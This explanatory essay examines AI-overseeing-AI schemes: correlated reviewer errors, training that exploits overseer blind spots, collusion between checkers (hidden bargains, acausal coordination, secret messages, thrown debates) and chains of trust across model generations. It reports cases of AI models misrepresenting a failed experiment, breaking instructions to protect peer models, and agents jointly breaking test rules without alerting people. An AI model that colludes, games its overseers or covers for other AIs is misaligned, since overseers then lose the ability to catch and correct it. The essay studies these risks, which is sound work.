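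A commenter who worked for a data storage company thought that even rough knowledge of safeguards would be useful, because although it is hard to say how likely one is to miss a rogue AI, it is easier to say what a new one might catch that the others don't. The commenter imagined hundreds of different detectors. One might search a neural network for a part that works out how quickly various poisons kill people, and another might watch for unusual processor use. Each might work only in a small fraction of cases, but together they might have decent odds of catching a rogue AI.

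Wentworth replied that the failures of such detectors would be "extremely highly correlated", even if the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose developers train all the detectors on an AI that follows simple habits, and a later version starts planning ahead. The detectors may all stop working at once, because they depended on the AI thinking in the old way.

Another commenter defended part of Wentworth's position by pointing out that even in ordinary engineering, failures aren't always independent. Disks from the same batch tend to fail together, and replacing a dead one puts extra strain on the rest. Engineers compensate with a larger margin of safety. But a checksum (a number computed from the data to reveal accidental changes) doesn't protect against someone who alters the data on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. The commenter thought a misaligned AGI would be more like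 such an attacker than a worn-out disk.

### When three overseers miss the same thing

Suppose three AI reviewers examine each change to the payment software, and any one of them can block it. Each misses 10% of the dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same dangerous change one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a type of attack that none of them met in training. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer misses a dangerous change, and *b* the share of its misses that have a common cause. All three fail if the common cause is present, which happens with probability *bp*, or if each fails for its own reasons. To a close approximation,

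miss rate = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)³

With *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, this is 0.02 + 0.0005, or about 2%. Three reviewers miss about a fifth as many dangerous changes as one reviewer does, but about twenty times as many as they would if their errors were independent.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. It suggests that the bank would do better to find one reviewer that goes wrong in different ways than to buy seven more like those it has. Adding seven of the same kind lowers the miss rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%, while halving *b* with the original three lowers it to about 1.1%.

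How the bank combines the verdicts also matters. If each reviewer independently blocks 5% of harmless changes by mistake, three reviewers that can each block a change will together block about 14% of them. A majority vote would block only 0.7% of harmless changes, but it would miss 2.8% of dangerous ones even if the reviewers' misses were independent. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to let any reviewer raise the alarm, as long as somebody has time to investigate.

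### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Three computers that run the same program protect a machine against a broken chip, but a bug in the program will affect all three. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to solve this by having separate teams write separate versions of the program. If the teams never spoke to each other, perhaps their bugs would be independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

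Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as often as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, some programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but can give different results once a computer rounds the numbers. People who have never met can still choose the same shortcut and overlook the same difficulty.

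Groups of three programs that voted still failed much less often, on average, than single programs did. But the experiment shows that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that separate authors make independent mistakes.

### AI models get the same questions wrong

Developers train language models on much of the same text, so we might expect their mistakes to overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

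Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the strangest case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks, because a well-written wrong option is meant to be tempting, and people would often choose it too. Sometimes the models are right and the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer to seven questions in a test of more than 12,000. For six of those, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, though, and most of the answers in the key were sound.

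For oversight, whether models fail on the same items matters more than whether they choose the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether nine models from seven developers failed on the same items. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

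To work out how many independent judges the nine were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if *φ* is 0 and as one if it is 1. The measured *φ* was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

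All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A single judge was wrong about 32% of the time, so these results fit the formula for common causes with a *b* of about 0.16. The bank example's assumption of one-fifth is therefore fairly realistic, at least for this task.

Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

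People often disagree about how to classify such sentences, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. But nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent ones on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and about 2.0 on a different test with more definite answers. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were worth between four and six independent people, so people's mistakes overlap too, but apparently not as much.

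Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning. Kohli's figures imply that the majority verdict was wrong on about 280 pairs, and that the judges disagreed on about 251 of those. A person who correctly settled every disagreement would have removed about nine-tenths of the mistakes, but would have had to examine 681 of the 1,000 pairs. About 29 mistakes would have remained because the judges all agreed on the wrong answer.

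*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote rejects a correct answer when most models agree on a wrong one, and a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so somebody who could tell which model to believe would have done very well.

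More sophisticated ways of counting votes don't seem to solve the problem. The stable methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors, even when they used the correct answers to set each judge's weight. It may be better to get a different kind of evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a test for when judges are likely to miss the same false claims. When the risk is high, the system checks the claim against outside evidence instead of relying on the judges' approval.

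The problem may also get worse as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models of different abilities. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more the models agreed than their accuracy alone would explain. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, AI overseers will share more blind spots as developers come to depend on them more.

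Nearly all of this evidence, however, comes from tasks in which a model picks from a short list of answers. Reviewing 6,000 lines of code gives models many more ways to differ, and two reviewers that examine different files first may find different bugs. Few studies have measured how much AI reviewers' mistakes overlap on such work.

### Overseers that prefer work like their own

An overseer can also share blind spots with the AI it oversees, which is worse than sharing them with another overseer. If the AI that writes the bank's software wrongly assumes that a function is safe to call twice, reviewers with the same assumption will approve the code, however many of them there are.

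Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, the largest of three Qwen judges rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. They couldn't show that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

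Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. This makes weaker models look better than they are and stronger models look worse, even if the judge has no loyalty to any model. A developer who uses an older model to evaluate a new, stronger one may therefore miss some of the improvement.

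A more capable judge should share fewer mistakes with weak models, but it may still favour its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it.

Models can also overlook their own mistakes in ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best models, ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A model checking the experiment would need to notice the faulty set-up, which GPT-6 Astra had shown it could overlook.

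*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees. Someone therefore still has to check their work, and a model that checks its own work may overlook the same mistake twice. Using another developer's model as the checker would be safer, although the evidence on shared mistakes suggests this only partly solves the problem.

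### Training finds the overseer's mistakes

The dangerous changes considered so far were whatever the main AI happened to produce. The problem gets worse when developers use an overseer to pick out something rare.

Suppose an AI proposes 100,000 plans for making its successor safe, and only 100 would work. The overseer approves all 100 good plans, but it also wrongly approves 1% of the bad ones, which is 999 plans. Only about 9% of the approved plans are good, even though the overseer judged 99% of all the plans correctly.

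If half of the plans were good, about 99% of those the same overseer approved would be good. Its reliability therefore depends on how many of the plans it judges are good. Developers who measure it on ordinary work, where most proposals are reasonable, may badly overestimate how well it will do on a problem that almost nobody can solve.

A second overseer helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would reject all but about ten of the 999 bad plans, and 91% of the plans both approved would be good. But if a fifth of the wrong approvals have a cause common to both overseers, about 206 bad plans get past both, and only a third of the approved plans are good. Correlation that seems tolerable when most plans are good can therefore leave mostly bad plans approved when good ones are rare.

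Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. If the AI starts out with the plans in this example, about 91% of its rewards are for plans that the overseer wrongly approved. Even without any intention to deceive, it will learn to produce more of these plans, especially if they share an easily imitated feature, such as a confident summary or a reference to an impressive-looking test.

Random faults are no more likely to occur where the overseer is weak, so an overseer that misses 1% of them will probably keep missing about 1%. But training selects for plans that the overseer wrongly approves, so its miss rate may rise far above the 1% measured beforehand. For example, the model in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues learned to imitate its judge.

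Using several overseers makes it harder for an AI system to find a trick that works, because the trick has to fool all of them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Groups of reward models did better than single ones, particularly when the models differed in their initial training and not only in the final stage. But language models trained against these groups still learned some tricks that fooled every member, because the reward models had similar weaknesses.

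Developers can keep one overseer out of training and use it only to check the result. If it fails in different ways from the overseers used in training, it has a good chance of spotting what went wrong. But if it rejects the new AI and the developers keep adjusting the training until it approves, they also select for flaws it misses, though more slowly than training does with the other overseers. Approval on the first try is therefore much better evidence than approval after fifty tries.

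### Are all of them aligned, or none?

Shared blind spots would be a serious problem even if all the overseers were trying to help. A more basic question is whether AIs with similar training would also tend to be aligned or misaligned together.

One reader proposed building many AGIs in the hope that the aligned ones would overcome the rest. The reader asked people to compare a single AGI, which had a 10% chance of being aligned, with larger groups in which exactly a tenth were aligned, up to 1,000 of 10,000. In reply, someone questioned whether a 10% chance of alignment would produce such mixed groups. People who give that figure often mean a 10% chance that all AIs built in a certain way will be aligned, and a 90% chance that none will. In that case, the 10% reflects uncertainty about whether the training method works, and building more AIs won't make the method work.

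If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. If each still has a 10% chance but either all ten are aligned or none are, the chance that at least one is aligned is only 10%. The chance that all ten are aligned is then also 10%, rather than the one in ten billion it would be if they were independent.

Whether developers should want the alignment of several AIs to be independent or correlated depends on what the AIs can do. If overseers can only raise an alarm, they are useful as long as one of them is aligned and competent, so developers should want their alignment to be as independent as possible. If AGIs have enough power to fight one another, a few misaligned ones might be enough to cause a disaster. A mixed group could then be the worst outcome, and developers would have a better chance if all the AGIs turned out the same way.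 This is a good argument for keeping overseers' powers narrow, as in the proposal for an overseer that can only shut another AI down.

There is reason to expect a good deal of correlation between the overseers' errors, because developers use similar methods, and a flaw in a method can affect every AI they train with it. When OpenAI's new training signal helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, a second copy of that model would not have provided an independent check on flattery. One commenter under *Godzilla Strategies* noted that in the films, people built Mecha-Godzilla around a Godzilla skeleton, which caused both monsters to turn on humanity. The commenter thought that AIs built for alignment would probably have a lot in common with the AIs they are supposed to control.

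But it also seems unlikely that the overseers are either all faulty or all sound. Some faults may depend on accidents of a particular training run, or on one company's choice of training examples. An older, weaker overseer may be unable to form the kind of plan that makes its successor dangerous. The studies of shared mistakes can't settle this, because they measure whether models know the same facts, not whether they pursue the same goals. Two models could make the same mistakes about Colombian law and still differ in whether they would report a dangerous plan.

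A developer who is unsure can at least avoid relying on AIs alone. A proof checker, a limit on what the software can access, and an engineer who reads a random sample of changes all have weaknesses, but those weaknesses don't come from a language model's training. Even a poor check of this kind may add more than another excellent AI. If the three AI reviewers at the bank miss 2% of dangerous changes, an unrelated check that catches only half of what they miss cuts that to 1%, a larger reduction than seven more AI reviewers could achieve.

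## Whether AIs set to watch each other would collude

So far, the AI reviewers at the bank have missed dangerous changes by accident. A reviewer might also understand what a dangerous line does and approve the change anyway because it expects to gain by keeping quiet. Testing it on planted flaws wouldn't reveal this, since it could report all of them and stay silent only about the real one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "AI collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Among people, collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. It may involve an explicit agreement or no communication at all, as when two petrol stations on the same road each keep prices high because the other does.

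### A bargain that people can't join

In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks 20 superintelligences with different goals would obviously cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. He argues that people couldn't join the agreement because, for example, they can't reliably predict a superintelligence's behavior from its code, so they can't tell whether it would keep a promise. In item 35, he concludes that playing AIs off against each other stops working once the AIs can reason about each other's code well enough to coordinate.

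In his example, a designer AI invents tiny machines for its human users but secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A checker AI examines the designs and secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit itself to sharing half the universe with whatever AI lets its design through. If the checker can verify that the commitment is real, it approves the design. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. A clever enough checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

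Some made-up numbers show why the checker might agree. Suppose it values a universe full of paperclips at 100 and a universe without any at 0. If it reports the designer, people might reward it with a paperclip factory, worth perhaps 0.001. If it keeps quiet and the deal works, it gets 50. Even if the deal has only one chance in 1,000 of working, keeping quiet has an expected value of 0.05, fifty times the value of the factory.

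This calculation assumes that the checker values its billionth factory as much as its first. An AI that valued its first factory at 90 would report the designer unless it thought the deal was at least 90% likely to work. So the argument is most worrying when applied to AIs with unlimited ambitions, and nobody knows how common such AIs would be among misaligned ones.

Yudkowsky also says the version with a commitment excludes human-level intelligences, because they couldn't verify the commitment. OpenAI hoped to automate alignment research with systems at about that level, so his example is a better argument against using superintelligences to check each other than against the early stages of OpenAI's plan.

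### Why different goals are not enough

Two misaligned AIs can have reason to cooperate even if they have different goals and don't like each other. Suppose one wants to make staples and the other wants to make paperclips. Each gets half the universe if they cooperate, and nothing if people shut them both down.

The checker would have no reason to accept the deal if it wanted the exact opposite of what the designer wants, which here means as few staples as possible. Every staple would be as bad for the checker as it was good for the designer, so no division of the universe could please both. In an online discussion in 2022, Yudkowsky accepted that if people could build two AIs with exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other, but he thought building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has.

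Another participant thought it would be easy to give two AIs opposite goals, since developers can reverse a numerical goal by putting a minus sign in front of it. Developers can do that to the score they use in training, but training two AIs on opposite scores may not give them opposite goals if they turn out misaligned.

The same participant argued that AIs with very different plans for the universe are bound to fight over it eventually, so any alliance between them would be temporary. That may be true, but they could still escape human control together and fight afterwards. The checker has less reason to accept a deal if it might be betrayed later, which is why Yudkowsky's example needs a commitment that the checker can verify.

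Yudkowsky added that if people could verify such commitments, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could bargain with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to make treaties with superintelligences, but people can also reward an AI for evidence, such as a bug report that an engineer can test. She can do this without trusting the AI reviewer that wrote the report, although the reviewer has to trust her to reward it.

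### Agreeing without a meeting

Very capable AIs might cooperate even if the bank forbade them to talk to each other, because each could predict that the other would reason as it does. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go and wait under the clock, because each can guess what the other will do. Alignment researchers call this kind of cooperation between AIs an acausal agreement, and *Godzilla Strategies* includes it among the known ways for a plan to fail. This depends on each AI predicting the other very accurately, and on people being unable to predict either of them.

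AIs can also collude without such powers of prediction. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) compares collusion between AIs with cartels between companies. It cites work showing that language models can exchange secret messages in ordinary-looking text without an overseer detecting them. It also describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

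Those pricing programs cooperated because doing so was repeatedly profitable, even though they had no large-scale goals and couldn't read each other's code. Two AI reviewers whose scores rise when they agree might similarly learn to approve each other's work, well before either is superintelligent.

People can sometimes train this behaviour away. In another simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, Chica and colleagues penalized pricing programs for charging more than the market average, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated the collusion. But prices are visible, whereas the bank would have to know about a flaw to penalize a reviewer for keeping quiet about it.

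### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that developers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He made the case in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In the 2025 work, he says that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea. Drexler mainly has in mind systems that answer questions, with some proposing plans and others criticising those plans. He lists six conditions that affect whether such systems could collude.

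| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | few AIs have to take part | many have to take part |
| Defectors | the plot can succeed without some of them | a single defector ruins it |
| Diversity | the AIs have similar histories and goals | they have different histories and opposing jobs |
| Communication | any two can exchange information freely | information passes only through limited channels |
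| Repetition | they deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes one decision and sees little of the others |
| Knowledge | they all know that these conditions hold | they lack knowledge of their situation |

At the bank, this might mean using reviewers from several developers and never showing one reviewer another's report. Each reviewer would have no memory of earlier changes, so it couldn't return the favor if another had kept quiet about a flaw. Any reviewer could stop a change by pointing out a flaw that an engineer can confirm.

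Drexler argues that developers have other reasons to build systems like this. Several different critics find more mistakes than one does, and limiting the connections between parts makes a large system easier to manage. A fixed model that doesn't learn from each case also gives more consistent results.

Human cartels offer some support for his list. Idowu and colleagues explain that companies collude more easily in an open auction with rising bids, because they can signal to each other and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. With sealed bids, a member can secretly undercut the others and win the contract. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices, since the announcements helped them coordinate. An AI overseer's reports should likewise be visible to people but not to the other overseers.

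AI developers also have an advantage over anyone investigating a human conspiracy. They can save a copy of an AI before it makes a decision and run that copy many times, changing what it knows or how safe it would be to report a plot. Drexler noted in the 2022 discussion that this could make some deceptions unwise for the AI, because it can't be sure which run is real.

Readers raised several practical problems. Developers put many AIs on the internet, where their communication is hard to limit. One large model often does a job better than a group of smaller, specialised ones, so companies have a reason to prefer it. Because large language models share so much knowledge, buying reviewers from three developers may give the bank much less diversity than it expects.

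### The demand for a theorem

Drexler was responding to the claim that superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude. To refute it, he needs only one kind of system in which they wouldn't, so describing another system in which they would doesn't rebut his argument.

Drexler's logic is sound, but neither he nor anyone else has built such a system. He describes conditions that make collusion harder and argues that developers could meet them. One reader objected that developers also need to know which approaches are likely to work. The reader thought that copies of the same AI were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that likelihoods matter, and said that for some purposes people should treat any number of copies as a single source of information.

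Yudkowsky replied to Drexler with what he called the standard argument. He said it is arrogant to think you can arrange for 20 entities much smarter than you to betray each other when they could all do better by cooperating, because they may think of a strategy you didn't. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities.

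Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to find a formal proof. He accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences includes one that betrays the others. But he was concerned with the superintelligences people could produce with current training methods before the world ends, and he thought he had good reason to expect those to cooperate.

Drexler is right that collusion isn't inevitable, but as Yudkowsky points out, this alone doesn't make a plan safe. If a developer would run the main AI only because other AIs check it, the developer needs good evidence that the AIs won't collude.

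Yudkowsky then conceded that people could probably get relatively weak AGIs not to cooperate, but asked how anyone would use them to keep stronger AGIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences with mock attacks. He said people could use them to prepare physical defences before hostile AIs appeared, while the defenders still had far more resources. By this point, the two disagreed mainly about how much systems that don't collude could achieve.

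Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the checkers never collude. An AI that has to catch other AIs lying must think about minds, opponents and deception. He would rather use one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. The need to think about such things is a real drawback of using AIs as overseers. But developers have already trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing about lies and betrayal, so it's hard to see how they could keep these subjects out of a model now.

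### Twenty checkers or twenty copies

Suppose an AI at the bank plans to steal money, and the plan works only if all 20 checkers keep quiet. If each checker independently has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A group of checkers can therefore be quite effective even if each one is unreliable.

If the 20 checkers are copies that always decide alike, the chance that all keep quiet is 90%, the same as with one checker. With four copies each of five different models that decide independently of one another, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

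Copies of a model don't necessarily make the same decision, though. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might report the plot in one run out of ten. Twenty runs of that model would then be as good as twenty different checkers. The 90% figure applies when the uncertainty is about whether the model ever reports plots. A capable AI that knows it is one of many copies might also deliberately choose one policy for all of them.

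The bank also has to take a single report seriously. If it waits for a second accuser, the plot by the 20 independent checkers survives about 39% of the time. An apparent counterexample to Drexler's claim about numbers is one reader's observation that dictators often keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough supporters for a coup. But a coup needs only some of the circle to join, while the theft needs every checker to go along with it, so adding checkers makes the theft harder.

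A checker may also be more willing to talk if it fears that the others will. If the other 19 are independent, the plot has only about a 14% chance of success even if that checker keeps quiet. Competition authorities use this fear to break up cartels by offering immunity to the first company that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel, while the European Commission fined the other members a total of 2.93 billion.

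They suggest doing the same with AIs. The first AI to report a plot would escape punishment and keep or improve its position, and later reports would earn less. But it may be hard to tell which AI was responsible for a plot, and a slightly modified copy could escape the penalty imposed on the original. An AI also has to believe people's promises and want what they offer. For the checker that values a universe of paperclips at 100, a 14% chance of even a twentieth of the universe is worth about 0.7, while the factory is worth 0.001.

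Copies that expect to make the same decision have even less reason to confess, because none of them can expect to confess first. If one stays silent, it can expect the others to stay silent too.

Some recent evidence suggests that language models will protect one another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes violated their instructions in order to protect another model. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) confirmed the effect in several models but found that they protected human colleagues about as much. The behavior therefore doesn't seem to be a special loyalty to other AIs, but it would still make a model a poor reviewer of its colleagues.

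Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone cooperated to break the rules of a test, and none of them alerted people. Nobody had asked the agents to check each other, so this doesn't show how AI overseers would behave. If each agent had had even an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far smaller or their decisions were closely related, and either way, having so many agents gave OpenAI no protection.

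### Debate between two copies

In several of the debate experiments, including those by Carro, Kenton and their colleagues, both debaters were the same model. This meets five of Drexler's six conditions for easy collusion: there are only two debaters, they have the same history, each reads what the other writes, they may meet thousands of times during training, and they can know all of this. The sixth condition is not met, because a single debater can defeat the collusion by exposing it.

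The debaters' opposite rewards also protect well against collusion, as long as the debaters mainly care about winning. But suppose the question is whether a new version of the model is safe to release, and both copies want it released. The copy assigned to argue against release complains about some missing documentation and loses the debate. It gives up a point, but both copies get what they want. They don't need a bargain like the one between the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker, because they have the same goal.

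Training would discourage debaters from losing on purpose if they did it often, because losing lowers their score. It would be harder to train away if the copies did it only on the few questions they cared about. So far, critics in the experiments have mostly had the opposite problem of attacking too much. That suggests today's models don't collude in debate by default, at least on mathematics problems where they have nothing at stake.

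One researcher who found Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups still thought collusion in a two-player debate would become almost certain as the debaters approached superintelligence. Nobody can test that yet, but developers could easily make debate safer than a debate between two copies of the same model. They could use another company's model as the second debater, hide each debater's identity from the other, or ask a third model to look for flaws without seeing the debate.

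Limiting communication is harder, because the judge benefits when the debaters can answer each other, as Kenton and colleagues found. If developers instead have each debater submit one statement without seeing the other's, the debaters will find it harder to coordinate, but the judge will lose some of that benefit.

### Competing for people's favour

A commenter under *Godzilla Strategies* thought Wentworth had overlooked how weaker parties benefit when stronger ones compete for their approval. Customers do better when they can choose between rival companies. Ruthless politicians treat people better when they might lose the next election, and small states do better when several superpowers want their support. Perhaps people could likewise reward whichever AIs helped them most.

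The commenter also disputed that adding an overseer means adding another dangerous AI. The same computers could run one very large AI, two copies of it, or two different AIs that check each other. The total power might be about the same in each case, but with two rivals, people could help the better one win.

Wentworth replied by imagining hundreds of Godzillas, with people helping the ones they like best. He thought a Godzilla would gain too little from people's help to watch where it stepped. AIs at around the human level could already copy themselves easily, learn from each other and coordinate on a large scale. He expected this to give them such an advantage that people's preferences would hardly matter.

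The commenter's examples depend on the weaker side having something to withhold. Customers can keep their money, and voters can remove a government because soldiers and officials normally accept the result of an election. Another commenter warned that competition between powerful parties can also make them exploit the weak more ruthlessly, and doubted that people could choose between rival AGIs.

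People do have that choice now, because developers decide which models to train further and which to shut down. As one reader noted, developers already prefer the versions whose answers people rate more highly. So Wentworth's reply applies to a later stage, when AIs can get computers and electricity without people's permission. The commenter is right that, until then, people have bargaining power and can use it to make AIs compete.

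People who reward AIs for competing have to know which AI deserves the reward. If two AIs compete for the approval of someone who can't judge their work, both have a reason to flatter her. Competition helps more when an AI can win by showing her a rival's mistake that she can check, but that also gives the rivals a reason to agree not to expose each other's mistakes.

Companies make such agreements too. Idowu and colleagues describe how France's three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans because these would undercut their own business. In 2012 a fourth company entered the market, and the other three launched cheap brands to keep their customers. The newcomer broke up the arrangement because it had no part in it. An outside AI overseer might do the same if its developer can keep it from learning that it would gain more by colluding.

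## Whether trust can be passed from weaker AIs to stronger ones

A bank that finds a good AI reviewer for its payment software will eventually need a more capable one, because the AI that writes the software will become more capable. If people can't judge the new reviewer themselves, the obvious judge is the old one, which they already trust.

*Godzilla Strategies* treats this as asking one monster to build another. A commenter replied that the serious versions of the plan start with a Tokyo policeman instead, roughly a normal human whom other people can understand. People use him, or a group like him, to train a slightly more powerful policeman who still does what the first one wants. The second helps train a third, and so on. People may end up with an extremely powerful policeman who is still on their side. Or, along the way, a policeman who is still aligned may warn them that the next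 one would be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to avoid it. The commenter took no position on whether the first step or the training would work.

The warning is the best part of this plan. If the bank's reviewer reports that it can't judge its successor, the bank loses some time but doesn't install a bad reviewer. However, the reviewer will give this warning only if it is still aligned and can tell that the task is beyond it. A reviewer that mistakes a dangerous successor for a safe one will recommend it.

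Wentworth criticized this approach by imagining a hundred creatures on a smooth spectrum from policeman to Godzilla, each trying to keep the next in check, while the mayor tries to direct Godzilla from the other end. He argued that adding a hundred levels made the original plan more complicated and more likely to fail. The reply was that there could be many chains, often interlinked. Some links would break, but people could survive a single broken link, just as Tokyo survives having some corrupt policemen.

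### Does a longer chain fail more often?

Suppose each AI has a 99% chance of making its successor aligned, and nobody repairs failures. After 100 generations, the chance that the latest AI is still aligned is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and falls below 1% if each step succeeds 95% of the time.

But using more steps also makes each step shorter. Suppose developers cover the same distance in ten big steps. If a step ten times as long is ten times as risky, each has a 10% chance of failing and the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time, so the number of steps hardly matters. If the risk grows with the square of the length, small steps are much better. Ten steps with a 10% risk each would then correspond to 100 steps with a 0.1% risk each, and the whole chain would succeed about 90% of the time. Some risks don't shrink with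 the length of the step. Someone can make a mistake in the training code however similar the two AIs are, and with risks like this, every extra step adds another chance to fail.

Interlinked chains could help a lot. Suppose each generation has three AIs, and one sound AI is enough to expose and replace the other two. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million, and 100 generations are almost certain to succeed. If a fifth of the failures have a cause common to all three, the chance of success falls to about 82%, still far better than the 37% for a chain with one AI per generation.

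However, the comparison with the Tokyo police makes a chain of AIs look safer than it is. A corrupt officer does limited harm partly because his colleagues, the courts and the newspapers didn't learn their values from him. A fault in the tenth generation of AIs in the chain can affect the training of every later one.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

These calculations treat each AI as either aligned or not. Often an AI will be only slightly wrong, and the outcome depends on what happens to that error in later generations. Let *e*ₙ be the percentage of dangerous changes that the bank's *n*th reviewer wrongly approves. If each reviewer helps to train the next, a simple model is

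*e*ₙ₊₁ = *k* × *e*ₙ + *d*

Here *d* is the new error that each generation adds, and *k* is the fraction of the old error that carries over. A *k* of 0.5 halves the inherited error at each step, while a *k* of 1.1 increases it by a tenth. The total error keeps growing if *k* is 1 or more, but if *k* is below 1 it settles at *d*/(1 − *k*), where each generation removes as much error as it adds.

Suppose the first reviewer is perfect and *d* is one percentage point:

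| *k* | Error after 10 generations | Error after 20 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | settles at 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 8.8% | settles at 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 16% | 57% | grows faster and faster |

A percentage can't exceed 100, so in the last two rows the growth stops when the reviewer misses everything.

In these terms, AI oversight is inherently unstable if *k* is above 1 whatever developers do. Supporters of AI oversight need *k* to be below 1, in which case the first reviewer doesn't have to be perfect. For example, if the first reviewer misses 20% of dangerous changes and *k* is 0.5, only about 0.02 percentage points of that original error remain after ten generations.

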